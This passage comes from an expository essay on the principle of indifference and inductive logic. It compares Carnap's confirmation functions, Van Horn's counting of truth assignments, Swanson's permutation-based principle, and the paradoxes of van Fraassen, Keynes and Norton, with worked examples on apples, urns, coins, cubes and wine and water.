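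c* has troubles of its own. It gives "all N apples are red" a probability of 1/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows, and no finite number of red apples can then give a positive probability to a law about infinitely many. Carnap's answer was to measure support for a law by the probability that the next instance conforms to it.

c* also depends on which predicates the language contains. With only Red, one red apple makes the next red with probability 2/3. If we add Sweet, there are ten structure descriptions for two apples, and in three of them both apples are red. The probability that both are red is therefore 3/10, and the probability that the second is red given the first falls to 3/5. With ten predicates it is 513/1,025, barely more than 1/2. Nobody has discovered anything about apples in the meantime. Carnap accepted that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language, but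 language invariance forbids this kind of dependence. Keeping λ = 2 while adding predicates avoids it, since the probability then remains 2/3, but the resulting function no longer gives structure descriptions equal weight.

### Hidden proportions in the premise

Van Horn defends equal weights by observing that c* violates R3, the requirement that irrelevant information make no difference. The sentences x₁ to xₖ share no letter with xₖ₊₁, so adding them to an empty premise should leave the probability of xₖ₊₁ at 1/2, but c* raises it to (k + 1)/(k + 2).

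He does not conclude that learning is impossible. He thinks Carnap ran into difficulty with c† because Carnap left background information out of the evidence, which he wanted to consist of observational reports. In some families of properties, each individual has exactly one property, as a die shows exactly one face. Carnap handled these families by redefining "state description" instead of adding that fact to the evidence. Jaynes had similarly criticized Carnap, arguing that different inductive rules correspond to different prior information, so that Carnap was looking for a general rule that doesn't exist.

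Van Horn's premise for a coin of unknown bias can also express prior information about apples. Let h_k be the proposition that the hidden proportion of red apples is k/K, for k = 0, 1, …, K, and give each apple K possible fine-grained states. The premise is that exactly one proportion is correct, that each apple is in exactly one state, and that if the proportion is k/K, an apple is red in exactly the first k of its states. The premise uses only ordinary formulas of propositional logic.

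In the smallest interesting case there are two apples and K = 2, so the proportion is 0, 1/2 or 1. Each apple has two states. If the proportion is 0, neither apple is red. If it is 1, both are. If it is 1/2, an apple is red in its first state only. Once we know the proportion and the two states, the colours follow, so the premise allows 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 truth assignments:

| Hidden proportion | Truth assignments | First apple red | Both apples red |
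|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 5 |

Counting these with equal weight gives

P(x₁) = 6/12 = 1/2

P(x₂ | x₁) = 5/6.

So seeing one red apple raises the probability that the next is red from 1/2 to 5/6, although every truth assignment has the same weight. R3 still holds, but it does not apply to x₁ here because the premise now mentions x₁ and connects it with x₂ through the hidden proportion.

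Each of the three proportions has a prior probability of 4/12, or 1/3. In general there are K + 1 proportions, each with prior probability 1/(K + 1). The 1/(k + 1) printed in Van Horn's paper must be a slip, since the values for k = 0, 1 and 2 would be 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to more than 1.

With a fine enough range of proportions, equal weights on the hidden cases approximate Carnap's c* as closely as one likes. For general K, the probability that the second apple is red given that the first is red is (2K + 1)/(3K). This is 0.7 for K = 10 and 0.67 for K = 100, and its limit is 2/3, the value that c* gives after one red apple.

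### Choosing the premise

This answers the objection that equal weights make learning impossible. Carnap derived his result from evidence that contained only the colours of the apples, and the same method of counting allows learning when the premise is richer. It is still an open question what justifies the richer premise.

The premise for two apples allows every combination of colours, so its deductive consequences about the colours are the same as those of an empty premise. Of its 12 truth assignments, five make both apples red, five make neither red, and each of the two mixed combinations gets one. The premise affects the probabilities of the colours only by attaching more hidden cases to some combinations than to others. By contrast, "the number is odd" excludes three faces of a die, and a single throw can refute it. No sequence of colours could refute the premise about hidden proportions,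 since a proportion of 1/2 is compatible with every sequence.

Other premises of the same kind lead to different conclusions. Suppose a grower believes that colour depends on two conditions, sun and soil. All the apples in a crate are red if both conditions are good, half are red if only one is good, and none are red if neither is good. The possible proportions are again 0, 1/2 and 1, but two combinations of conditions now lead to 1/2. There are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 truth assignments. The first apple is red in eight of them and both are red in six, so after one red apple, the probability that the next is red is 3/4 instead of 5/6.

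More extreme premises are just as easy to write. If the proportion of red apples can only be 0 or 1, seeing one red apple makes it certain that the next is red, as under c₀. If the proportion can only be 1/2, the probability stays at 1/2 whatever is observed, as under c†. The choice of hidden cases therefore determines how much observations change the probability, as the choice of λ does in Carnap's continuum.

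Van Horn and Jaynes could accept all this, since someone who knows about sun and soil should reason differently from someone who doesn't. That is a complete answer for the grower, because the hidden cases describe something the grower believes. It works much less well for a customer who knows only that the apples came out of one crate and that "red" means the same thing each time. Most of us would expect the customer to learn something from ten red apples, but the customer's information doesn't include a list of possible proportions, let alone a set of states for each apple. The customer can either write down only what they know in propositional form, in which case the counting theorem keeps their probability for red at 1/2, or add hidden cases and so assume more than they know.

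Carnap's approach has an advantage here because it lets the probabilities depend on the fact that Red(a) and Red(b) contain the same predicate, which the customer knows. Van Horn loses this information when he replaces the propositions with the letters x₁ and x₂, and restoring it through a hidden proportion also requires a prior over proportions. However, Carnap could not derive c* from the shared predicate alone. He also had to assume that structure descriptions deserve equal weight, and he did not claim that this was the only acceptable choice.

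The philosopher John Norton thinks that no formal system can avoid such additions. *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* argues against any logic that defines support purely by the deductive relations among propositions. Such a logic must treat all complete descriptions of the world alike, so the strength of support depends on how many descriptions there are of each kind. But one can always split a description into several more specific ones, and different ways of splitting can change the strength of support in opposite directions. Norton proves that if support must still settle on a stable value however one refines the descriptions, and if small changes in large counts make little difference, every strength of support converges to the same value and the logic becomes useless. He concludes that the substance of an inductive inference must come from outside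 the calculus.

The proof does not apply to Van Horn's function, which does not meet the stability condition. Splitting the four combinations of colours into five, one, one and five cases changes the probability from 1/2 to 5/6, and Van Horn would say that it should, since the split expresses new information. Norton would call the choice of split an earlier judgment about inductive support. Norton's description fits the customer better, because nothing the customer knows favours this split over the grower's, so choosing the split as a premise amounts to choosing a prior.

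The move still makes disagreements easier to examine. If the grower and a neighbour give the next apple probabilities of 3/4 and 5/6, they can compare their premises and see that one counts two ways of getting a half-red crate and the other only one. They can then check the sun and the soil. If they had merely picked different values of λ, they could not have worked out from the numbers what to look for.

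## Permuting the vocabulary of predicate logic

When Van Horn replaced sentences about apples with letters, he lost the predicate they shared. The inductive logicians kept it, but they imposed their symmetries on probabilities assigned before any evidence. In *The Principles of Probability* (Springer, 2026), the mathematician Jason Swanson keeps the predicates and states the principle of indifference for any premise. He considers Jaynes's formulation of the principle notable but not rigorous.

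Swanson uses predicate logic, extended only to let a sentence join infinitely many others with "and" if they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A premise may also be an infinite set of sentences. This removes the limitation in the example of the ravens and crows, since one can now describe infinitely many birds individually or cover them all with "every x is black".

In his terminology, an inductive theory is a set of statements of the form P(A | X) = p that obeys nine rules. These include the addition and multiplication rules, and a rule that gives equivalent queries the same probability on equivalent premises, but they do not include indifference. A theory need not assign a probability to every sentence.

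### What a probability space leaves out

Textbook probability theory, which follows Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 work, starts from a set of outcomes and assigns weights to its subsets. For a die, the six outcomes have weights that sum to 1. Swanson maintains that one cannot formulate the principle of indifference with outcomes and weights alone.

With the die, we can check whether the weights stay the same when we swap two outcomes, but this only tells us whether they are equal. To find out whether they should be equal, we need a description of the information that is separate from the weights. The set of outcomes is a poor substitute because swapping any two of its members leaves it unchanged, so a rule based on such swaps would make every finite space uniform. For example, it would give "six" a probability of 1/2 in a space whose only outcomes are "six" and "not six". A statistician could list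 the permitted swaps by hand, but would then have to justify the list.

Assigning probabilities to sentences instead of events does not by itself solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives axioms for sentences that match the usual ones for events. No probability is negative, logical truths have probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms depend only on which sentences are logically true or incompatible, so they allow both a fair die and a loaded one. Swanson's principle also uses the symbols inside the sentences.

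### Permuting symbols in a proof

The signature of a language consists of its names, function symbols such as +, and predicates, including relations such as "x precedes y". It excludes variables, the equals sign and logical words such as "and" and "every". A permutation of the signature maps its symbols one to one onto each other. It must send names to names, and relations to relations with the same number of places.

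We apply a permutation π to a sentence by replacing all its symbols at once. If π swaps the names a and b, "a precedes b" becomes "b precedes a", and "a precedes everything" becomes "b precedes everything". If the language also contains "follows", another permutation swaps "precedes" and "follows", turning "a precedes b" into "a follows b".

Like the inductive logicians, Swanson permutes whole names and whole predicates. With two apples and the predicates Red and Sweet, there are only four permutations, because we can swap the names or not, and swap the predicates or not. None replaces a predicate with its negation, so his principle covers constant and predicate exchangeability but not strong negation.

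Swanson first proves that A follows from X exactly when π(A) follows from π(X), so these permutations preserve deduction, as renaming does in propositional logic. Applying π to every line of a derivation of A from X turns axioms into axioms and keeps each step valid, so the result is a derivation of π(A) from π(X). Applying the inverse permutation proves the converse.

Mathematicians rely on this fact whenever they assume something "without loss of generality". Suppose there are three objects, each either red or blue but not both, and we want to prove that two have the same colour. We pick one and assume it is red. If another object is red, we have our pair, and if not, the other two are both blue. We don't need to repeat the argument for the case where the first object is blue, because swapping "red" and "blue" leaves the premise and the conclusion unchanged and turns the proof for red into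 the proof for blue.

The principle of indifference extends this from proofs to probabilities. An inductive theory satisfies it if, for every permutation π of the signature,

P(π(A) | π(X)) = P(A | X)

whenever the right-hand side has a value and the theory assigns probabilities on the premise π(X). If π(X) is logically equivalent to X, then A and π(A) are equally probable given X. Swanson motivates the principle with arithmetic. If we exchange + and × everywhere, it is still the same arithmetic, with each symbol now meaning what the other used to mean, so there is no reason for any probability to change.

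A premise and this principle together determine a sentence's probability if every theory that satisfies the principle and assigns the sentence a probability on that premise assigns it the same probability. In each example, Swanson also constructs at least one such theory, which shows that the principle is consistent with the premise.

### A book of unknown colour

It is a familiar fallacy to conclude that a book has probability 1/2 of being red because it is either red or not red and we have no reason to favour either. Swanson points out that the same reasoning would give 1/2 to black and to blue, and the three probabilities would add up to more than 1.

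To test the argument, Swanson uses a signature with one name, b for the book, and one predicate, R for red. The premise contains no information. A permutation cannot exchange a name with a predicate, so the only permutation leaves both symbols unchanged. The principle then requires only that P(R(b)) equal itself. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, Swanson constructs a theory by giving weight p to a situation in which the book is red and 1 − p to one in which it is not. All these theories satisfy the principle, so it does not determine the probability that the book is red.

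Van Horn's theorem gives R(b) a probability of 1/2 on an empty premise, and the argument from three colours does not refute this. Red, black and blue can each have probability 1/2 if the premise allows a book to be all three at once. If the premise is that the book has at most one of these colours, four cases remain, and counting gives each colour 1/4. On that same premise, Swanson's principle makes the three colours equally probable because we can permute the predicates, but it allows their common probability to be anything up to 1/3. That probability is exactly 1/3 if the premise also includes that the book has one of the three colours.

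### A coin with two named sides

For a coin, Swanson uses three names: s₀ for tails, s₁ for heads and c for the side that comes up. The premise is

s₀ ≠ s₁ and (c = s₀ or c = s₁).

The three names have six permutations. One of them swaps s₀ and s₁, which turns the premise into s₁ ≠ s₀ and (c = s₁ or c = s₀). This is equivalent to the original premise. The same swap turns "c = s₁" into "c = s₀", so heads and tails are equally probable. Since the premise makes heads and tails exclusive and exhaustive, each has probability 1/2.

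Apart from the identity, the other permutations all move c. Swapping c and s₀, for example, turns the first part of the premise into c ≠ s₁, which rules out heads. Swapping the two sides is the only nontrivial permutation that preserves the premise, and we need no others.

A similar problem arises with predicates. Suppose t is a trial and the premise states that everything is either a success or a failure but not both. Swapping "success" and "failure" preserves the premise, so t succeeds with probability 1/2. If the premise also states that every success is good, the swap turns this into "every failure is good", which does not follow from the premise. The principle then no longer determines the probability of success.

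Most people would be surprised that calling success good makes any difference. Jaynes's urn had the same problem when the premise stated which balls were red. Van Horn's method gives a definite but stranger answer. If the trial is the only individual, success has probability 1/3, because three cases remain: a good success, a good failure and a failure that is not good.

Swanson recovers 1/2 by adding the assumption that the success of t is independent of whether all successes are good. This assumption is reasonable, but it is a judgment of irrelevance that does not follow from any permutation. He also recovers 1/2 by removing "every success is good" from the premise and giving it probability 1 instead. This solution is worse because the remaining premise treats success and failure alike, so the principle must also give probability 1 to "every failure is good". It is then certain that everything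 is good, which "every success is good" was not meant to imply.

### Balls of two colours

Suppose an urn contains three balls, each either black or white, with at least one of each colour. The signature has three names for the balls and two predicates for the colours. We can permute the names in six ways and either swap the colours or not, and all twelve combinations preserve the premise.

One ball must differ in colour from the other two. It can be any of the three balls, and it can be either colour, so there are six possible colourings. Permuting the names turns "only ball 1 is white" into "only ball 2 is white" or "only ball 3 is white". Swapping the colours turns "only ball 1 is white" into "only ball 1 is black". Together, these changes can turn any colouring into any other, so each has probability 1/6.

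Next, take two balls without requiring both colours to occur. There are now four colourings, and again every permutation of the names and of the colours preserves the premise. Swapping the colours turns two white balls into two black ones. Either swap turns "white, then black" into "black, then white". But no permutation turns a pair of the same colour into a mixed pair, because names and colours are replaced throughout the sentence. If the balls match with probability p, the principle gives

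P(both white) = P(both black) = p/2

P(white, then black) = P(black, then white) = (1 − p)/2

and leaves p open. For any number N of balls, Swanson finds only that m white balls are as probable as N − m.

The value of p also determines how much we learn from the first ball. The first ball is white with probability 1/2, so the probability that the second is white given that the first is white equals (p/2)/(1/2) = p. This probability is 1/2 under Carnap's c†, which makes learning impossible, and 2/3 under his c*. Swanson's principle permits both values, so it avoids Carnap's objection to equal weights, but it gives no reason to choose a value that allows learning.

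Swanson stresses that the first example works only if both colours must appear. With three balls, this requirement excludes the two uniform colourings and leaves six, any of which a permutation can turn into any other. With four balls, the requirement is not enough, because it leaves eight colourings in which one ball differs from the rest and six with two balls of each colour. No permutation turns one kind into the other, so the probabilities are again undetermined.

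### Exchangeable random variables

Swanson's language can express set theory, so he can also treat real numbers and random variables, which are quantities with a probability distribution. He applies the principle to a point on a rod, a point on a circle and Bertrand's random chords. For a general collection of random variables, he proves that the corresponding theory satisfies indifference exactly when the variables are exchangeable.

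Each variable gets a name, and the basic premise consists of the axioms of set theory. The names don't appear in these axioms, so permuting them leaves the premise unchanged. Indifference therefore requires that swapping the first and second variables in any statement leave its probability unchanged, and likewise for every other permutation. Exchangeability is the same requirement in the language of random variables.

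Repeated throws of a coin with an unknown bias meet this requirement, but many ordinary statistical models do not. Suppose an engineer models the lifetimes of two pumps, with an average of ten years for one and five for the other. The lifetimes are not exchangeable, so the theory violates indifference. The engineer has done nothing wrong, though. The violation arises because the distributions reflect test results that distinguish the pumps, and the premise does not include those results.

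### Defining a second number

Adding defined symbols can change which permutations preserve a premise. In another of Swanson's examples, c is a number that is either 0 or 1, and the premise also includes 0 ≠ 1 and 0 < 1. Swapping 0 and 1 would turn 0 < 1 into 1 < 0, so the swap does not preserve the premise. No other permutation determines the probability that c = 0, so it can take any value.

Now define d as 1 − c. Since c is also 1 − d, swapping c and d preserves the enlarged premise. The swap turns "c = 0" into "d = 0", which is true exactly when c = 1. The two values of c must therefore be equally probable, with probability 1/2 each. The definition adds no fact about c, but it makes a previously undetermined probability definite.

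The effect is less predictable with three values. Let c be 0, 1 or 2, and define d by exchanging 0 and 1. As before, swapping c and d shows that c is as likely to be 0 as 1. One might hope to bring in the value 2 by also defining e, which exchanges 0 and 2:

| c | d | e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

But with e in the language, even the first conclusion no longer follows. The table shows that if d = 0, then e = 1. Swapping c and d turns this into "if c = 0, then e = 1", which is false, so the swap no longer preserves the premise.

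Other definitions avoid this problem. Let d be the number after c and e the number after d, counting 0 as the number after 2. Then c is also the number after e, so replacing c with d, d with e and e with c preserves the premise. This renaming turns "c = 0" into "d = 0", which is true when c = 2. Applying it again gives "e = 0", which is true when c = 1. All three values must therefore have probability 1/3. How much Swanson's principle determines depends on which abbreviations someone has introduced.

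Swanson says this happens because the definition changes the meaning of c. Nothing in the larger language distinguishes the original number from its reflection. If c was originally 0 with probability 0.9, a reasoner who has lost track should give "c = 0" the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 1/2. This would be a good explanation for someone who found the two names on an unlabelled sheet, but it is less convincing for someone who remembers just having defined d. That person could use a new predicate to add "c is the original number" to the premise, but then the swap would change the premise, and the probability would be undetermined again.

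The same calculation supports Van Horn's conclusion if one accepts R2, his requirement that definitions leave existing probabilities unchanged. The probability that c = 0 is 1/2 after we define d, so it must have been 1/2 before. Van Horn thinks the definition reveals a symmetry in the original problem, whereas Swanson thinks it creates a new problem.

### Why the rule is optional

Swanson calls indifference so natural that it would have made sense to include it among his basic rules, but he gives two reasons for leaving it out. The first is that it applies only to predicate logic and would make the rules for predicate logic differ from those for propositional logic. This is weak, since Clayton and Waddington had already stated a version for propositional symbols, and one could add such a rule to both parts of the system.

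The second reason is much stronger. If indifference were mandatory, the logic could not cover all of modern probability theory, because it would exclude the model of the two pumps and every other collection of variables that is not exchangeable.

His discussion of defined symbols adds a third reason. Any inductive theory can be extended to a language with a defined symbol while keeping its old probabilities, but a theory that satisfies indifference may violate it once extended. For example, if c is 0 with probability 0.9, the theory satisfies indifference until we define d. Making indifference a basic rule would therefore invalidate the general theorem about definitions.

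Van Horn, whom Swanson does not cite, argues that indifference follows from requirements that any extension of deductive logic to plausible reasoning should meet. Swanson accepts the first of these, R1, since his rule about equivalent premises and queries has the same content. He also accepts that adding a definition need not change the old probabilities. But he does not accept that a single function must assign probabilities for every problem, and Van Horn's proof depends on this.

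In Swanson's system, Van Horn's steps for renaming s to t produce a second theory, which gives t the same probabilities that the first theory gave s. This second theory need not agree with anything the first theory may already contain about t. Van Horn has only one function, so for him the two sets of probabilities must agree.

Swanson's system is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an extension of deductive logic must include indifference. It contains ordinary predicate logic, and its nine rules are complete under certain conditions on how the premises are connected, meaning that they derive exactly the probability statements that hold in every model of the given probabilistic assumptions. The system has models of both a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999.

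Van Horn could again reply that whatever supports the figure of 0.999 belongs in the premise. That is a fair criticism of the two-pump model, which includes the test results only as two different averages. But an engineer can calculate correctly with those averages without first expressing the results as sentences, and Swanson's logic is meant to cover such calculations.

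## Redescribing the possibilities

Van Horn's and Swanson's rules both apply to a premise that is already written, but most situations can be written as a premise in more than one way. Suppose a friend is about to draw a counter from a bag. Indifference gives red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are listed as "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if they are listed as "red", "blue" and "green". Philosophers call a list like this, in which exactly one possibility must be true, a partition. The usual objection to the principle of indifference is that its answers depend on the partition.

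Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, takes an example from Keynes. You know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, so indifference gives France 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain make up the British Isles, so the man comes from either France or the British Isles, and indifference now gives France 1/2. The problem arises in a mild form even with a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if the cases are the ways a coin could land, "edge" should presumably be one of them.

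Keynes tried to restrict the principle so that it would not apply to two lists related in this way. This restriction is hard to use when one can always divide the possibilities further, as with lengths and volumes.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989), in the chapter *Indifference*, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. He asks how probable it is that a cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre. If we take 2 centimetres as the unit of length, the side lies between 0 and 1, and the question is whether it is at most 1/2. The area of a face and the volume then also lie between 0 and 1, and we can spread probability evenly over any of the three:

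| Quantity taken as uniform | What "side at most 1/2" means | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Side length | length at most 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Face area | area at most 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | volume at most 1/8 | 1/8 |

Unlike Keynes's two lists, these descriptions are equally detailed. Each length goes with exactly one area and one volume, so any statement about a cube's length has an equivalent statement about its volume. But equal intervals of length do not correspond to equal intervals of volume. Cubes with sides below 1/2 take up half the range of lengths but only an eighth of the range of volumes.

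Van Fraassen accepts that essentially similar problems must have the same solution, and he shows how powerful this rule can be with an example. Five bridges cross a river by way of two islands. Bridges 1 and 2 lead from the near bank to the islands, 4 and 5 lead from the islands to the far bank, and 3 joins the islands. A storm has destroyed each bridge with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and a traveller wants to cross. A boat coming downstream faces the same problem, except that it needs broken bridges instead of intact ones, and bridges 2 and 4 exchange roles. The boat therefore has the same probability of getting through as the traveller has of crossing. Since the boat gets through exactly when the traveller can't cross, both probabilities are 1/2.

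This redescription matches the 32 possible states of the bridges one to one. The example gives the probabilities for the individual bridges, whereas the cube factory problem gives none. Van Fraassen objects that the principle of indifference supplies different probabilities depending on how the same problem is worded, and so breaks the rule that makes symmetry arguments convincing.

Many writers reply that the problem is not well posed until someone says which quantity is uniformly distributed. Van Fraassen answers that this abandons the principle, because the principle was meant to turn an incomplete description into definite probabilities and is not needed once the description includes them.

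He also considers a more sophisticated rescue. If the unit of measurement is irrelevant, equal ratios should be equally probable, so that a length between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 2 and 4. Probabilities then depend on logarithms. For cubes with sides between 1 and 3, the probability of a side of at most 2 is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. Calculating with face areas, which range from 1 to 9, gives the same probability, since log 4/log 9 equals log 2/log 3. The rescue works only for ranges that exclude zero, so it cannot answer the original question about the factory.

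It also fails for a mixture of wine and water, an example from Richard von Mises. A glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of liquid, including at least 1 of wine and 1 of water, and we want the probability that at least half is water. Applying the logarithmic rule to the proportion of water, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, gives about 0.27. Applying it to the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/9 and 9, gives 0.5. Van Fraassen concludes that the principle may remind us to look for symmetries but is not "a rule to determine initial probabilities a priori".

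He regards the matter as settled, but the classical theory still has defenders. The draft paper *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012) rejects the charge of inconsistency, along with those of circularity, limited applicability and reliance on unjustified empirical assumptions.

### Splitting one case and not the other

With the formal versions of indifference, we can see exactly which redescriptions change the answer. Let r be "the counter is red" and n be "the counter is not red", with the premise that exactly one of them is true. Renaming invariance and Van Horn's counting theorem both give r probability 1/2. Adding the premise m ↔ n, which introduces m as a second name for n, does not change this probability.

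Splitting n into blue and green requires more than the condition that n is true just when exactly one of b and g is true. When the counter is red, that condition allows b and g to be both true or both false. Each of the two original cases then becomes two, and r still has probability 2/4.

To split only n, the premise must state that exactly one of r, b and g is true, and that n ↔ (b ∨ g). Three truth assignments remain:

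| Counter | r | n | b | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | true | false | false | false |
| Blue | false | true | true | false |
| Green | false | true | false | true |

Counting now gives r a probability of 1/3. If we also divide the red counters into crimson and scarlet, there are four cases, two of them red, and the probability returns to 1/2. With j kinds of red counter and k kinds of other counter, the probability is j/(j + k), which can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1.

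R2, the requirement that definitions make no difference, implies the drop to 1/3 when combined with the value for three colours. Someone who starts with red, blue and green gives red 1/3. If they then introduce "not red" as an abbreviation for "blue or green", the 1/3 must stay the same, and they now have exactly the premise in the table. Someone who starts with "red" and "not red" gives red 1/2, then reaches the same premise by splitting "not red" into blue and green. They cannot both keep their probabilities, and R2 applies only to the first person, because only that person added a definition.

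Clayton and Waddington's renaming invariance is weaker and does not require 1/3 here. The only renaming that preserves the premise swaps b and g, so it makes blue and green equally probable and leaves red open. In the system that makes each letter true with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of red is

(1 − p)/(1 + p).

This is 1/3 if p = 1/2 and 1/2 if p = 1/3. A person who accepts only renaming invariance can therefore keep the original 1/2. But if this person stops using the letter n, the premise becomes a 3-urn and the probability of red must drop to 1/3. A superfluous abbreviation would then affect this probability, which is what R2 was meant to prevent. Swanson's principle for predicates has the same consequence, since it too allows only blue and green to change places.

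### New evidence or new wording

Sometimes the drop to 1/3 is sensible. Suppose you know only that the counters may or may not be red, and you then read that the manufacturer makes them in red, blue and green. You have learned that there are two ways of not being red and only one way of being red, and many people would lower their probability for red.

Suppose that every counter has a number on the back, and you record whether it is odd or even, but only for counters that are not red. This also splits one case and leaves the other whole, and counting again gives red a probability of 1/3. Nobody should change their mind about the colour because of this. Van Horn has a good answer, which is that you also know the number on a red counter is odd or even, and this belongs in the premise. Including it splits both cases in two, and the probability of red returns to 1/2.

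Colours are harder. The obvious way to split "red" is into shades, but blue and green have shades as well, and there is no natural place to stop. An interior decorator may know forty shades of red and two hundred other shades, while a child knows one red and ten other colours. If each lists these in the premise as the colours the counter might have, the decorator gives red a probability of 40/240, or 1/6, and the child gives it 1/11. The decorator knows more than the child about colours but no more about the bag, and it is hard to see why knowing more about colours should make red more probable.

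The decorator's extra words would cause no problem if the premise did not connect them with the counter. But Van Horn requires the premise to include everything one knows, so those connections are hard to leave out.

The cubes raise a similar difficulty. Van Horn represents a quantity between 0 and 1 by one letter for each of its binary digits. Apart from the borderline case, a side is at most 1/2 when the first binary digit of its length is 0, or equivalently when the first two digits of the area or the first three digits of the volume are 0. Counting therefore gives a probability of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether the letters describe length, area or volume.

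Putting all the descriptions into one premise does not help either. Such a premise could divide the lengths into two equal intervals, the areas into four and the volumes into eight, give each interval a letter, and include the geometry that connects them. Areas of 1/2 and 3/4 correspond to volumes of about 0.35 and 0.65, which split two of the eight volume intervals. That leaves ten possible cases, and the side is at most 1/2 in only one of them. The probability that the side is at most 1/2 is then 1/10, a value that none of the three original descriptions gives.

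### Norton's state of complete ignorance

Norton thinks critics have blamed the wrong assumption. In his view, the principle of indifference is almost a platitude, and the paradoxes arise only because we insist on expressing ignorance as a probability.

He states the principle for belief in general: if we have no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes, we should believe each to the same degree. He adds a principle of the invariance of ignorance, which extends Jaynes's relabelling argument. It applies when two descriptions cover the same possibilities, exchanging terms turns one into the other, and repeating the exchange restores the original. A person ignorant of the outcome must then distribute belief the same way under both descriptions.

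Requiring an exact exchange rules out resolving the paradoxes by arguing that one description is better than the other. In Keynes's example, one might argue that a list of three countries is somehow better than a list of two. Norton finds this far-fetched, and no such argument is possible in his version of the wine-and-water problem. There, the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. The probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3 if we spread probability evenly over the ratio of water to wine, but 1/3 if we spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water. Exchanging the words "water" and "wine" turns each description into the other, so any feature that seems to favour one has a counterpart that favours the other.

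In this case the exchange itself suggests a solution, since it makes "more water" and "more wine" equally probable. But Norton proves that exchanges can also conflict. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it instead by

1 − x

or by

1 − √(2x − x²).

Both also range from 0 to 1, and both give back x when applied twice. The first exchange makes x as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8, and the second makes it as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.4. So x is as likely to be above 0.4 as above 0.8, and the probability that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8 is zero. The same argument with other numbers gives zero probability to every other part of the range, although the total must be 1.

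Jaynes acknowledged in a 1973 paper that the wine-and-water problem might leave so much unspecified that no solution could satisfy all the resulting invariances. Norton notes that Jaynes's later book omits this admission and dismisses "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a problem. Norton considers the dismissal circular, because its only basis is that Jaynes's method cannot handle such cases.

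Norton prefers to keep all the equalities and see what state of belief they describe. Indifference assigns a degree of belief I to each of France, Ireland and Great Britain, and a degree I′ to each of France and the British Isles. France is on both lists, so I = I′. The British Isles therefore get the same degree of belief as Ireland, which is only a part of them. Merging and splitting other possibilities shows that every proposition that is neither certainly true nor certainly false gets the same degree I.

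Norton reaches the same conclusion without using lists of different lengths. In his example, a coded message is about to arrive concerning two outcomes, "land" and "sea", which may both occur. Each of the 16 logically distinct statements about them has a code number. There are two code books, and each number stands for a statement in one and for its negation in the other. Norton argues that if you are completely ignorant, learning which book is in use should not change how credible you find the message with a given number, unless it is a logical truth or a contradiction. "Sea" must then be exactly as credible as "not sea", and the same holds for every other contingent statement and its negation.

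All these degrees are equal if we also assume that a statement is at least as credible as any statement that implies it. "Sea but not land" implies "sea", so "sea" is at least as credible as "sea but not land". "Not sea" implies the negation of "sea but not land", so that negation is at least as credible as "not sea". Since each statement is as credible as its own negation, "sea but not land" is also at least as credible as "sea", and the two are equally credible.

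Probabilities cannot behave like this. Ireland and Great Britain exclude each other, so the probability of the British Isles is the sum of theirs, which would require

I = I + I

and hence I = 0. A different scale would not help, as Norton (2006), in the preprint of *Ignorance and Indifference*, proves. Suppose that some operation ⊕, which need not be ordinary addition, combines the degrees of two exclusive propositions into the degree of "one or the other", and that the result strictly increases with each of them. The equalities give I ⊕ I = I. Now write F for the degree of belief in a contradiction. "Ireland or a contradiction" is equivalent to "Ireland", so I ⊕ F = I as well. Since ⊕ is strictly increasing, I = F, and we would have to believe every undecided proposition as little as we believe a contradiction.

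Norton explains the conflict by noting that additive degrees range from complete belief to complete disbelief, so a lower degree for A means a higher one for "not A". Ignorance is different, because someone who has no idea whether A is true also has no idea whether "not A" is.

### Where the argument for a single degree can fail

Norton's state of ignorance is the crude logic of "true", "false" and "undecided" that only R4 excluded from Van Horn's system. R4 requires "Ireland or Great Britain" to be strictly more credible than "Ireland" whenever Great Britain is possible, whereas Norton requires only that it be no less credible.

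A choice between two offers supports R4. Suppose you could win £100 if the man is Irish, or £100 if he is Irish or British. You would choose the second offer however ignorant you were, because it pays whenever the first does and might pay when the first doesn't. Norton could reply that this comparison justifies the choice even if you believe both propositions to the same degree. But it would be strange to prefer the second offer and then deny that it is more likely to pay.

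The code-book argument also has a weakness, because replacing every statement by its negation reverses the logical relations between them. In one book, the message for "land and sea" implies the message for "sea". In the other, the same two numbers stand for "not both" and "not sea", so the implication runs the other way. Norton assumes that the reasoner knows the logical connections among the propositions, so swapping the books changes something the reasoner knows. Negating only the letters would not do this, since it turns "land and sea" into "neither land nor sea", and each of these holds in one of the four possible cases.

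Norton replies that the exchange is symmetric enough, because it covers the same set of propositions and making it twice restores the original. That seems too weak, since he introduced perfect symmetry to rule out any difference that could justify unequal beliefs.

The argument from Keynes's example does not use negation, so a defender of probability has to resist it at an earlier point. The defender can say that no one who knows that the British Isles consist of two countries on the list is still indifferent between France and the British Isles. Norton would agree that such a person is not completely ignorant. He thinks equal probabilities are appropriate only for people who know enough to identify the right partition.

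### How much invariance is possible

Halpern and Koller derive equalities much like Norton's but keep the laws of probability. They ask how much a method of inference can still conclude if its conclusions must not change when the possibilities are redescribed.

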